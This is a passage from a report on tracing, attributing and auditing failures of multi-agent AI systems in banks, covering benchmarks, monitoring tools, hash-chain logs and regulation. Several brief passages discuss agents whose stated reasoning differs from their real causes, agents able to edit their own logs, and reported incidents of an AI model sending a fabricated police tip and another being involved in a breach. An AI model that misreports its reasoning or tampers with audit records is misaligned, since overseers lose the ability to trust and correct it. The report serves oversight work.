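Knowing the right answer does little to help find the faulty step. When Bakish and colleagues gave their system the right answer, its step accuracy on the short logs fell to 52%, a drop that could be due to chance. So an investigator using such a tool may not find the faulty step more easily, even if they know that the wholesaler defaulted and what its true revenue was.

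### Whether the test sets are comparable

The results in the table are broadly comparable because they use the same logs and labels, although the models differ. Results on other test sets don't belong in the same ranking. For example, Bakish and colleagues say AgentRx introduced a test set of first unrecoverable failures from several fields, so its target is closer to TraceElephant's definition than to the earliest decisive error.

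Who&When Pro is the largest of the newer sets. According to *ReCast* (2026), the set's makers planted one error in a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This produced 12,326 failures, each with a known cause. Papers use different parts of the set. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests on 1,750 multi-agent runs and *DeFA* (2026) on a sample of 300. *BLADE* (2026) tests on three kinds of system, after removing data that revealed where the errors were.

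A planted error can also leave clues unrelated to the mistake. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the planting process left no written reasoning after the faulty step in the set's 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game. A rule that always named the last step with reasoning, and ignored what was written there, was right 99.7% of the time. Small models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 58.8% and lost 4 points.

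Which method works better can also depend on whether the failures are planted or natural. On another test set, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple program that looked only at the words of one step at a time. Both found 50.3% of the errors overall. The program found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A bank should test any attribution tool on the bank's own past failures, because a tool that scores well on planted errors may do worse on natural ones.

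Natural failures can also make methods look more accurate than they are. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* found that always naming the last step was right in 67% to 96% of its cases, which mostly involved customer-service agents that gave up too early. No single action caused these failures, so the labels put the fault at the step where the agent gave up. The paper recommends reporting how far a method beats such simple rules. Several published systems still clearly outperformed these rules on other data.

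### Why the step is hard to find

The most obvious obstacle is the length of the records. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods found almost none of the decisive steps in logs of 93 to 130 steps. A mistake also tends to become visible well after it happens, so readers notice the symptom first. In the loan, the most conspicuous oddity is a £3m cap for a small wholesaler, which appears in the credit agent's work. Bakish and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 located 10.8% of errors at the fifth step or later when reading the raw log, and 40.5% with the influence graph.

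Omissions are even harder to trace because nothing in the record can be identified as the fault. In *VERSE* (2026), researchers planted faults in successful runs and asked an AI model to find them. When the fault removed content by ending the work too early, the model named the message after the fault in all 169 cases. If the model did the same with the loan, it would blame the credit agent for the mark that the orchestrator dropped. Counting many failures wouldn't correct this error, because each dropped mark would be wrongly counted against the credit agent.

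Some failures have no single decisive step. When the twelve treasury agents moved £60m against a limit of £40m, stopping any one of them would have left the total at £55m. The bank would have had to stop four, and any of the 495 possible groups of four would have been enough. The ninth transfer broke the limit, but only because of the order in which the transfers arrived. The more useful explanation is that somebody had given the twelve agents individual limits that added up to £60m.

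*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) similarly observes that failures in planning and dividing up work often can't be traced to one faulty agent. The cause may also be in a file. In one *TRACE* (2026) test case, an agent follows an instruction file that sets the limit for the standard payment route at $50,000, although the current policy sets it at $25,000. The agent sends a $45,000 invoice down the wrong route, and later steps proceed despite two signs that the purchasing department should review it. A tool that can only attribute failures to agents would attribute this one to the agent that followed the file.

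Some researchers therefore consider multiple causes, including causes other than agents. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents and steps in one failure. *POIROT* (2026), which studies a simulated medical team, includes a technical platform and a human among the possible causes. Seven components give 128 possible combinations, so a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time. A bank's list of possible causes should likewise include instruction files, limits, suppliers and staff.

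### Running the task again from a chosen step

Reading a trace can identify a step that may have caused the failure, and the bank can test this by running the task again. It can use repeated runs, as it did for the credit agent's decision, but here it restores the whole system to the moment before the suspected step, makes one correction and lets all the later agents continue.

Correcting the revenue would test whether the document agent's misreading caused the failure, and restoring the "low confidence" mark would test whether the orchestrator's summary did. The summary is harder to test because the result depends on whether a loan officer opens page 7, and an officer who knows about the test will probably look more carefully than usual.

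Testing every step of a 50-step task by rerunning it five times from each one would take 6,375 steps, about 128 times as many as the original run. Testing only three suspect steps, such as 10, 20 and 30, would take 465, plus some unchanged runs for comparison. It therefore makes sense to have an AI model draw up a short list of suspect steps and to test only those. *VERSE* takes a similar approach. It found that reading a trace reveals the kind of failure much more reliably than its location, so it gives the system tools to test its diagnoses.

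Someone also has to supply the right action for each step. This is easy for a revenue figure on page 7, but much harder for a judgement such as whether a director's explanation was convincing. Even when the right actions are known, a rerun may not show which step caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter* used replay to look for the action that made the correct result impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent had abandoned the task.

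### From the agent that caused it to the person who answers for it

Suppose the tests show that the document agent's misreading caused the loss. We can conclude that the agent's owner, a manager in the operations department, is responsible only if we also assume that whoever owns an agent answers for everything it causes.

Such a rule is worth adopting because everyone knows in advance who will have to answer for a failure, and nobody can escape by blaming the software. But the bank has to choose the rule itself, because a trace can show only whose agent was involved.

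Without that rule, the answer depends on what the owner knew, what she could change and what her job required. She may have measured the agent's error rate, found one misreading in 2,000 applications and reported it. The head of business lending may then have decided that no later step needed to check the page. In that case, the head of lending bears more responsibility, even though the trace of the loan is the same.

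Finding the cause of a failure, or failing to find one, does not establish who is responsible. In the treasury case, nobody can name a decisive agent, but the person who approved the twelve limits may still have to explain them. A clearer scan would have prevented the wholesaler's loan, so the faint scan passes the counterfactual test, but the wholesaler did nothing wrong by uploading it.

The bank needs to identify both the causal fault and the accountable person because they lead to different actions. If it identifies only the fault, an engineer may repair the document agent while the process still has no check on page 7, because nobody with the authority to add one has had to consider it. If it identifies only the person, that person may explain the loss to the board while the agent misreads another ten applications the next day.

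Traces and repeated runs can provide evidence of what caused a failure, but accountability depends on job descriptions, approvals and what people knew before the loan. Financial regulation also has rules about which senior managers are responsible for what.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. An engineer misled by an attribution tool may waste an afternoon, but a manager could lose her job. Even the best method in the table named the wrong step in 45% of the short logs and 71% of the long ones, and Bakish and colleagues warn against treating such results as definitive assignments of blame. Asking several models wouldn't settle the cause, since *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges can disagree about it even when given the same information.

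*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests storing the automated proposal separately from the attribution that a person has signed. For the wholesaler's loan, the bank could record "document agent, misread page 7" as the tool's proposal, add the results of the repeated runs, and have a named investigator sign the causal finding. A separate entry would state who was accountable for the lending process and under which rule or approval.

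## Monitoring tools and what each can show

To follow the £12m from page 7 to the payment, an investigator needs software that collects the spans, stores them and makes them searchable. A bank can choose from four kinds:

- Open-source tracing tools, such as Langfuse, Arize Phoenix, MLflow and Opik, record the steps of applications built on language models. A bank can install them on its own servers.
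- Commercial products include LangSmith, which specialises in agents, and general monitoring suites such as Datadog, Dynatrace, Splunk and Honeycomb, which started with ordinary software and later added agents.
- Cloud providers offer consoles for agents that run on their services. Examples are Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Microsoft's Foundry and Agent 365, and similar tools from Google.
- Research tools, such as AGDebugger and Docent, help people study recorded runs in more depth.

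Some of the open-source tools now belong to larger companies. The database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January 2026, and Dynatrace completed its purchase of Arize, the maker of Phoenix, on 1 October. ClickHouse has promised to keep Langfuse's core features under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run and change the software. Dynatrace plans to add Arize's features to its own suite over time while Arize continues to support Phoenix. A bank that has installed either tool can keep running its copy whatever the new owners decide, but it would need somebody to supply security fixes.

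### What the makers claim

The table covers Langfuse version 4, released in August (Langfuse, 2026), and Phoenix up to version 22.0.1, described in its November release notes (Arize, 2026). Other entries come from Honeycomb's documentation, AWS's *Preparing for agentic AI*, and the October 2025 post by paulshealy on what is now Microsoft Foundry. These are the makers' own claims, not test results. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes AGDebugger. A dash marks a point that a bank would have to ask the maker about.

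| Tool | Actions | Messages between agents | Stated reasoning | Group patterns | Help with attribution | Runs in the bank's own systems | Open export |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langfuse 4 | Model calls, tools, agent steps | Within inputs and outputs | If recorded | Spikes across runs | Text search; graph of one run | Yes | Through an API |
| Phoenix 22 | The same, plus decision steps | Within inputs and outputs | If recorded | SQL queries that the bank writes | Filters that relate a step to its neighbours | Yes, even without internet access | OpenTelemetry's file format |
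| Honeycomb | Model calls, tools, agent steps | Calls from one agent to another | If recorded | – | Timeline sorted by agent | – | – |
| Amazon AgentCore | Inputs, outputs, tool use | Advice to log them | Reasoning steps | Advice, but no named feature | Tracing and debugging | No, in Amazon's cloud | Works with OpenTelemetry |
| Microsoft Foundry | Tool calls with inputs and results | A separate span | Planning steps | Collaboration on one task | Path to the failed agent, tool or task | No, in Microsoft's cloud | OpenTelemetry, with Microsoft's additions |
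| AGDebugger | Full run history | Yes, and a person can edit them | – | – | Replay after an edit | Yes | – |

Independent descriptions of the remaining tools are short. Wang and colleagues describe MLflow and Opik as tools for tracing, evaluating and monitoring agents. The survey *Agent System Operations*, by a different group of Wang and colleagues, describes MLflow as having come from traditional machine learning and LangSmith as especially strong at debugging agents built with the LangChain framework.

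All these tools depend on what the agents' software sends them. Honeycomb's timeline, for instance, sorts steps by the agent's name. If the five loan agents sent no names, all their steps would appear under "Unknown", and if two agents shared a name, an investigator couldn't tell their steps apart. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends no agent names, so Honeycomb advises customers to add them before the data arrives. Honeycomb also groups traces by a conversation ID. If the bank used the application number as that ID, a loan that waited two days for approval would appear as one record even if its trace had broken in two.

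Microsoft's tool records an agent's planning steps. These are stated reasoning and may differ from what actually caused the agent's actions, so the tool may not fully support the promise in Microsoft's post that customers can see "not just what the system did, but how and why".

The column on group patterns is the weakest. AWS advises financial firms to test for emergent behaviour, including in extreme scenarios, to establish what normal collaboration looks like, and to raise alerts when agents depart from it. AWS names one of its own products for much of its other advice, but none for this. A bank that wants to catch the twelve treasury agents would have to build the test itself.

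#### Running the tool inside the bank

A bank that installs a tool on its own servers keeps customers' accounts out of another company's systems but has to secure the tool itself. Until version 21, released on 2 November 2026, Phoenix didn't require a login by default when other machines could reach it over the network. A bank with an older version should check whether somebody turned logins on, since the traces may contain full copies of what customers uploaded.

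Some features are also missing or cost extra outside the maker's cloud. Langfuse charges for certain governance features on a bank's own servers, and its assistant for turning plain language into filters works only in its cloud. A bank can do without the assistant, but it may need the governance features to use the tool at all, so it needs to check their price before committing to a tool that is otherwise free.

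The tools change quickly. Phoenix went from version 18 to version 22 between July and November 2026, and version 22 removed a group of fields from its filters, so a saved search that used one of those fields would need rewriting. Langfuse will stop supplying security fixes for version 3 at the end of January 2027. The bank should therefore test its important searches after each update, on a loan for which it already knows the right result.

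#### What open export means

A tool can export an open file format and still use field names that other tools don't recognise. Phoenix exports traces in OpenTelemetry's format, but Groves complained in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that OpenInference, the tracing software Phoenix relies on, replaces OpenTelemetry's standard field names with its own. He made the same complaint about Langfuse. If he is right, another tool could open the bank's exported file but not find the model's name or the number of tokens.

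Groves works for Datadog, which competes with both makers, and he gave his talk three months before Langfuse released version 4. His advice is sound whether or not the complaint still holds. A bank should export the records of one loan, look at the raw spans and compare the names in them with the official list. OpenTelemetry offers a program called Weaver for this check. The bank should do this before signing a contract, because afterwards it may have years of records that only one tool can read.

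### Following the loan through Langfuse

Suppose the wholesaler has defaulted and the bank runs Langfuse 4 on its own servers. The bank records the full text of every step and adds the application number, 4471, as metadata. The orchestrator writes its summary for the credit agent in a step called `write-summary`. The investigator searches with the filter bar, which Langfuse's *Filter search bar* explains. The table shows what these searches should return.

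| Question | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to this loan? | `metadata.application:4471` | Every step, from every agent |
| Did anything fail? | `metadata.application:4471 level:ERROR` | Nothing |
| Where does the warning appear? | `metadata.application:4471 "low confidence"` | The document agent's result and the orchestrator's summary step, but no step of the credit agent |
| Which other summaries lost a warning? | `name:write-summary input:"low confidence" -output:"low confidence"` | Summary steps with the phrase in the input but not in the output |

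The third search finds the summary step, where the investigator can see that the mark is in the input but missing from the output. The fourth search looks for the same loss in every loan the bank has recorded. Langfuse's examples use the minus sign with other fields, so the bank should first run this search on the wholesaler's loan to check that the minus sign works with `output:`.

The investigator can also read the whole trace. Langfuse (2025) introduced a view that puts the text of all the steps on one long, searchable page. A second view draws the run as a graph. Langfuse's *Agent Graphs* explains that the graph can either merge all steps with the same name or show each call separately. For the loan, showing each call is more useful, because merging the orchestrator's calls would hide which one lost the mark.

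Langfuse normally infers the arrows in this graph from the timing and nesting of the steps, so the arrows don't show what information passed between steps. The feature is also still changing. Langfuse declared its graphs generally available in November 2025 but described the graph view as a beta in July 2026.

#### What the searches miss

The search for "low confidence" depends on exact wording because, according to Langfuse's *Full-Text Search*, it matches only whole words, and several words only as an unbroken phrase. It would miss a document agent's warning worded as "confidence: low" or "this figure is hard to read". The fourth search would also return a summary that changed "low confidence" to "uncertain figure", wrongly suggesting that the warning had been lost.

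The bank can avoid both problems by storing the mark as a separate field and checking it with code. Langfuse 4 can run short Python or TypeScript programs on live steps. One could compare the input and output of every summary and give a score of 0 if the mark had disappeared. Langfuse's monitors can send a notification when a quality score crosses a threshold. The notification doesn't stop the payment, so the bank would have to connect it to a program that does. The bank would also have to measure the delay, because only 23 seconds passed between the misreading and the payment.

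This check works because the orchestrator received the mark and dropped it in the same step. If it had received the mark in one step and written the summary in another, a program that checks one step at a time would have found nothing wrong with either. Under version 4, Langfuse no longer supports evaluators that judge a whole trace. Phoenix may be better here. Since August, its filters have been able to refer to a step's parent, children and siblings, so a user could search for loans in which one step contains the mark and a later one doesn't.

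#### What the tool can't answer

The investigator can't learn from these searches whether the credit agent would have referred the loan to an officer if the mark had reached it, because Langfuse stores only what happened. To find out, the bank has to restore the mark and run the later steps again. AGDebugger comes closer to answering the question, because it lets a developer edit a message in a recorded run and replay the run from there.

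A search for all transfers by the treasury desk would return the twelve withdrawals, and the chart above the results would show a spike in the minute they were made. But the chart can plot only the number of steps, their duration or their model cost, so it wouldn't show the £60m total or the desk's £40m limit. In Phoenix, the bank could write an SQL query to add up the amounts, if it had stored them where the query can reach them. In both tools, the pattern becomes visible only if somebody thinks to group the agents by desk.

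### What the tools have in common

The two surveys find similar strengths and gaps. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang et al.) concludes that open-source tools are most mature at recording what agents do. Tools that organise or analyse the records are fewer and more specialised.

The survey lists 20 open-source tools and classifies 12 as working with both single agents and groups, six as for single agents only, and two as specifically for groups. Those two are AGDebugger and ReDel, which records and replays runs in which agents create further agents. Four of the five analysis tools are for single agents only. One of those four is Hodoscope, which helps people explore patterns of behaviour across many runs and would otherwise be an obvious choice for a bank that doesn't yet know what it is looking for.

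Wang and colleagues say part of the problem is that most methods assign their result to a run, an agent or a step, although some faults arise in the connection between agents. They cite the AgentLeak study, which found that agents can expose private information in messages to each other even when the final output contains none. In the loan example, the identity agent might send a director's passport number to the pricing agent, which doesn't need it. A tool that checked only the final offer to the wholesaler would miss this.

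The comparison table in *Agent System Operations* has the same gap. It rates 17 tools on four types of measurement (system load, cost, document retrieval and performance) and on whether they collect logs and traces. All 17 collect traces. No column covers messages between agents or group behaviour, so a bank couldn't use the table to find out whether a tool would detect the treasury problem.

*Agent System Operations* argues that current tools are still largely designed for monitoring and give too little help with finding and repairing faults. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the wholesaler's loan, an agent that handles expense claims classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it. Every span has a success status, and the trace shows the normal path from receipt to payment.

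They suggest tools should also store checkpoints, which are copies of the agents' memory and surroundings at a given moment. With a checkpoint from just before the orchestrator wrote its summary, the bank could restart the loan from there instead of rebuilding that moment from the trace. They also suggest recording a model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gave to each possible next token. The bank might then see that the document agent's model gave "12" only a slightly higher probability than "1.2". A bank can collect such numbers in full only if it runs the model itself.

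#### Tests of detection quality

Neither survey measures how many faults Langfuse, Phoenix or any other product would find in the same set of runs. *Agent System Operations* reports an experiment, but only on its own monitoring system. An agent was given 32 tasks, such as processing refunds, and repeated each three times. Faults were planted in 72 of the 96 runs, for example by making the agent choose the wrong order or skip a policy check. Different forms of help were then added one at a time.

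| What the agent had | Right final result | No unsafe action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Repair after a failed run | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| Also detection during the run | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| Also identification of the faulty step | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The second row is the most useful for a bank. Repairs made after a run corrected almost every final result but couldn't undo an unsafe action, such as changing the wrong customer's order. The safety improvement came from interrupting the agent while it was working. A bank comparing products should therefore check whether each tool can stop a run. A tool that only displays finished traces would help explain the £600,000 payment but not prevent it.

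The detector found all 72 planted faults and raised no false alarms in the 24 normal runs. It did much better than AI judges did in the larger detection tests, probably because the planted faults were clear. With only 24 normal runs, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 12%. In a bank with 100,000 runs a day, that would mean almost 12,000 false alerts each day.

A bank can compare the products itself by testing each one on the same planted faults, including at least one that involves several traces. The results would depend partly on the bank's settings and instrumentation, which is another reason not to rely on a maker's demonstration.

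### When the bank buys the agent

Everything so far assumes that the bank can record what its agents do. If a supplier's agent runs on the supplier's machines, the bank sees only what it sends to the agent and what it gets back. This is a more serious problem when the supplier does more of the work.

If the bank buys only the document agent from a supplier, it has the accounts it sent and the £12m figure it got back. Comparing them shows that the supplier's agent made the mistake. The bank can't tell whether the model misread the page or a script removed the decimal point, so it can't judge whether a proposed repair would fix the cause. If the agent was uncertain about the figure but returned no confidence mark, the bank wouldn't know.

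If the supplier runs the whole loan process, the bank sends an application and receives an approval for £600,000. The misread revenue, the dropped mark and the £3m cap are all on the supplier's side, so the bank would know only that the process had approved a bad loan.

#### What the bank can record by itself

The bank can route the supplier's agent through a gateway, a program the bank controls that passes on every request for data or action. If the document agent needs the wholesaler's accounts, the gateway records which files it asked for and when. Wang and colleagues found that recording at this boundary captures activity that tools inside the agent's software miss, but gives less information about what the agent was trying to do. The bank could establish that the agent opened the right file and still not know how it interpreted page 7.

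The bank can also test the agent from outside by sending it documents whose figures the bank already knows. Faint scans and unusual layouts should make up much of the test, because rare faults would seldom show up in ordinary documents. The bank needs to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. It can also use an ordinary program to compare the revenue the agent returns with last year's figure, which requires no help from the supplier.

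#### What a contract can secure

Some suppliers already pass on traces. Anthropic hosts agents for customers as Claude Managed Agents, and Phoenix has been able to receive records of their sessions since October. Honeycomb reports that these traces already use OpenTelemetry's names. But customers design these agents themselves, so they learn little new from the traces. The example suggests that technology isn't the main obstacle to sharing traces, though the supplier of a finished lending agent may want to protect its instructions and methods.

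For the document agent, the bank could ask for the following:

- the spans for its own applications, including hand-offs, in OpenTelemetry's format and while the agent is working;
- the source page and a confidence mark with every figure;
- the version of the model and instructions in every record, with notice before either changes;
- a test copy of the agent, including older versions for an agreed period, so that the bank can change an input and run a decision again;
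- the same records from any agent that the supplier itself buys from another company.

The test copy may be the easiest to negotiate. It lets the bank find out what affects the agent's decisions without seeing the supplier's instructions. It is also more informative than a written assurance, since the bank can send the wholesaler's accounts again and see whether the agent still returns £12m.

A contract can't give a bank records that the supplier doesn't have. If the supplier's model provider returns only summaries of the reasoning, the bank can't get the full text. The records a bank gets under its own contract also can't show what happens across several banks. Suppose ten banks buy treasury agents from the same supplier, and the agents all withdraw money from one counterparty in the same minute. Each bank's trace would show a few sensible transfers, and only the supplier could see the whole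 pattern. A bank could ask the supplier to report when its agents act together in this way, but the supplier would have to do this without disclosing what its other customers did.

### What banks themselves report

The makers' material gives evidence that banks buy monitoring software, but no results from a bank. Dynatrace told investors about a deal in the third quarter of 2026 with a major US bank whose total contract value now "exceeds nine figures", which probably means more than $100m. It didn't name the bank or say whether the contract covers AI agents, and it sells monitoring for many other kinds of software. Dynatrace also reported that more than 1,100 customers use its own agents, but these help run the customers' computer systems, so the figure doesn't show how many customers monitor agents of their own.

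The AWS post is written for financial firms, and one of its two authors formerly headed cyber defence for Bank of America in Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The post describes what a bank should build but gives no example of a bank that has done so.

A bank's own account would be more useful than any of these claims if it reported how many planted faults its tool found, how many alerts were false, and how long investigators took to find a cause before and after they had the tool. It should also state which agents the tool covered, because a good result for an assistant that drafts emails would be weak evidence that the tool would perform well on loans.

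## Records that count as evidence, and what supervisors ask for

The bank may have to show its trace of the wholesaler's loan to people with no reason to trust the bank, such as a supervisor, a court or the wholesaler's lawyers. An audit record is the part of the telemetry that the bank keeps, protects and can use as evidence for such readers. An engineer looking for a slow database can tolerate a missing step or a clock that runs half a second late, but either flaw could decide a dispute over £600,000.

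Goli (2026), an engineer at the American bank Capital One, makes a similar distinction in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*. Goli argues that security teams can describe what an agent may do, but also need evidence to reconstruct what it did. The loan record needs the properties below to serve as evidence.

| Property | Meaning | How the loan record could lack it |
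|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The record contains every relevant step | The document agent ran a script that nobody logged |
| Integrity | Nobody has altered an entry since the system wrote it | After the default, somebody changes £12m to £1.2m |
| Time order | A reader can establish what happened first | Two machines' clocks disagree |
| Access control | Only the right people can read the record, and no agent can edit it | The payment agent can write to its own log |
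| Retention | The record still exists when somebody needs it | The bank deleted it after six months |

Completeness is the hardest to establish, because reviewers can't inspect an entry that is missing. The bank can compare its log with another system's records. If the payment ledger lists 412 loan payments for one day and the agents' log contains only 410, either the log lost two entries or something other than the payment agent sent money. Numbering each agent's entries also helps, since a jump from 87 to 89 shows that an entry was lost. Neither check would find a step that the agent never reported and no other system recorded.

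The agents may run on separate machines, and if their clocks differ, the log can show events in the wrong order. In the trace, the document agent finished at 14.1 seconds and the credit agent started at 14.3. If the credit agent's clock were half a second slow, the log would record its start at 13.8 seconds, as if it had begun without the revenue figure. The bank should synchronise the clocks, but it can also use the message records. An agent can't receive a message before another has sent it, so matching send and receive steps establishes their order even when the clocks are wrong.

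TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends keeping records where the agent cannot access them and treating the agent's own account of what it did as a claim. The system that received the agent's request provides better evidence. The bank can still get this evidence when a supplier hosts the agent, because it has the logs of its own databases and login system.

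Retention periods need to allow for faults that are noticed late. If a bank bases its retention period on how quickly it usually notices faults, it will lose the records of those it notices later. The same article reports that Anthropic took 72 days to detect a fabricated tip that one of its models had sent to the police, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. The wholesaler defaulted after eight months.

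### The hash chain

A hash chain is a common way to protect the integrity of records. Entry n stores the hash hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), where H is the hash function, hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash and eₙ is the content of entry n. Changing an entry therefore changes its hash and every later one.

A toy hash function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the amount in the new entry (in thousands of pounds) and divides by 997. The remainder is the new hash. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

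| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revenue: 12,000 | 10 × 0 + 12,000 = 12,000 | 36 |
| 2 | Cap: 3,000 | 10 × 36 + 3,000 = 3,360 | 369 |
| 3 | Payment: 600 | 10 × 369 + 600 = 4,290 | 302 |

After the default, someone at the bank changes the revenue in entry 1 to 1,200 to make it look as if the document agent read the page correctly. The hash of the altered entry is 203, but the log still contains 36, so a check fails at entry 1. If the person also replaces 36 with 203, the check fails at entry 2, whose hash should now be 45 instead of 369.

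Somebody who can edit the whole log could recalculate every hash. The chain would then be 203, 45, 53, and every entry would pass the check. To catch this, the bank has to keep a copy of the last hash, 302, where that person can't change it, such as with its outside auditor. If the bank deposits a hash every hour, an insider has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries unnoticed.

The toy function is far too weak for real use because it has only 997 possible results. For example, revenue of 12,997 gives the same hash as 12,000. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

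If the last hash is stored safely, the chain can reveal that somebody changed, removed, inserted or reordered entries. Without that hash, somebody could delete the last of three entries and the first two would still pass the check. The chain protects the order in which entries reached the log. When five agents write at the same time, this can differ from the order in which they acted.

The chain can't show that an entry was true or that nothing was left out. The revenue of £12m was wrong from the start, and the hash of 36 protects it just as well as it would have protected the right figure. If the document agent's script never produced an entry, the entries on either side would still link up.

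Under Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify that a copy of electronic data matches the original, usually by comparing hashes. This establishes only that the copy is authentic, so the other side can still argue that the original was wrong.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board published its final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), four of the twelve recommended practices concern company-wide governance, and the other eight cover managing AI risks from inception to retirement. The board can't bind banks, and in its June consultation it called the practices a menu, not an international standard. The practices matter because national supervisors belong to the board and can draw on its work.

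InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the final version links the intensity of human oversight to each use's risk and importance, and to the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* adds that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. More intensive oversight will be "critical" in higher-risk uses.

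The bank should log every test of an approval trigger, with the values it used, including the tests that let a loan through without approval. For the wholesaler's loan, the bank might require approval whenever the revenue figure carries a "low confidence" mark. If the log contains only the approvals that agents requested, an investigator can't distinguish a loan that didn't need approval from one where the mark had disappeared.

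The June consultation is more specific about what to record and test. The right-hand column applies its suggestions to the report's two main examples.

| Suggestion in the June consultation | Example |
|---|---|
| Give each agent its own documented identifier | The database log separates the identity agent from the credit agent |
| Record the reasoning at each point where an agent decides for itself | The credit agent's stated reasons for approving £600,000 |
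| Record the data and tools the agent used | The identity agent opened the files of two directors |
| Record the outcome, including how the agent interpreted success | The payment agent treated the task as done once the money had left |
| Test how agents interact, before and after deployment | All twelve treasury agents receive the same bad headline |
| Monitor continuously, or with AI, where necessary | An AI monitor compares page 7 with the extracted revenue |

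The consultation emphasises patterns of tool access, because they can show that an agent is doing more than its task requires. These patterns are stronger evidence than the agent's stated reasoning. If the identity agent normally opens two files for each application and one day opens 400, the record of its database requests is enough to justify asking why.

The consultation's most useful suggestion for the treasury desk is to test agents together, because a joint test would reveal the £60m outflow before the bank risked any money. The consultation also suggests restricting agents' contact with other agents and outside systems until the firm is confident that they can interact safely.

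Records can also show whether human oversight works. The consultation recommends looking for reviewers who always approve what an agent proposes, and for reviewers who override it so often that the agent may be at fault. To do this for loans, the bank would have to log what the officer saw and how long the decision took. If the officer approved a loan after four seconds without opening page 7, the approval is poor evidence that anyone checked the revenue.

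The consultation suggests that contracts for agents from suppliers include rights to access, audit and information. It also mentions pooled audits, in which several customers share one auditor. If several banks use treasury agents from one supplier, the shared auditor could check whether the agents all react to the same signals, without revealing one bank's transfers to another.

#### The end of the "synthetic employee"

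In June, the board advised firms to adapt their human resources controls to agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The final guidance drops this advice, the only withdrawal the news accounts mention. According to CNA, firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

Comparing agents to employees has some merit, because an agent, like an employee, should have a manager, a job description, limited access to systems and a file that records changes to all three. But the comparison fails when the bank wants to predict behaviour. An employee who has assessed loans carefully for five years will probably do so tomorrow, whereas an agent's conduct can change overnight. PYMNTS quotes the final guidance as saying that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, "especially if they gain access to new tools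 or receive new prompts". An agent's good record is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave after somebody edits its instructions.

Interviewing an agent is also different from interviewing an employee. After a bad loan, a manager can ask an employee what she was thinking, and she can answer from memory. An agent asked the same question may only produce a plausible account from the text available to it, so the bank has to rely on the records it made at the time.

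### What national supervisors have said

The UK's FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. They cover central registers, which list every agent a bank runs. TechRadar's article recommends recording each agent's owner, its access and the model it runs on. A bank could also record each agent's spending limits and the accounts it can draw on.

A register makes the logs more useful because it lists the agents that should appear in them. If the database log shows activity from an agent that isn't in the register, the bank has an unapproved agent or an out-of-date register. If a registered agent has been active in the payment system but has no traces, its instrumentation is missing. The register could also have prevented the treasury problem. Sorting the agents by desk would have put twelve limits of £5m, £60m in total, next to a desk limit of £40m.

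The US has less guidance on agents. The model-risk guidance of 17 April 2026, which covers how banks test and control the models they use, excludes agentic AI. In October, US agencies were still asking banks questions.

If the credit agent calls a conventional statistical model to estimate the chance of default, the guidance would presumably still apply to that model, but the exclusion would leave out the agent that decides which revenue figure to give it. A bank could therefore validate the model perfectly and still base the loan on the £12m revenue figure. The bank still has a general duty to manage its risks, so it would be unwise to read the exclusion as permission to run agents without testing them.

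Some securities regulators are also experimenting with AI systems that assess other AI systems, according to The Asian Banker's account of a supervisory toolkit. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, to which these regulators belong, finalised the toolkit on 25 May 2026. A supervisor that used this method would, like the banks, need someone to check its monitor.

### Binding duties in the European Union

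The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score.

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes, and support monitoring of the system in use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, broadly the company that develops the system, to keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months.
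- Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must also monitor how the system operates.

Articles 19 and 26 require financial institutions to keep these logs as part of the records they already keep under EU financial services law. A bank that builds its own loan agents is both a provider and a deployer.

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending EU law that entered into force on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The December 2027 date applies to credit scoring. Systems already in service by then are covered only once their design changes significantly, and it isn't obvious whether a new model or a rewritten instruction would count.

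The wholesaler's loan would probably fall outside these rules even after 2027. The Act's category covers only natural persons, which excludes the wholesaler if it is a company. That would change if the wholesaler were a sole trader, or if the bank scored the directors personally because they had guaranteed the loan.

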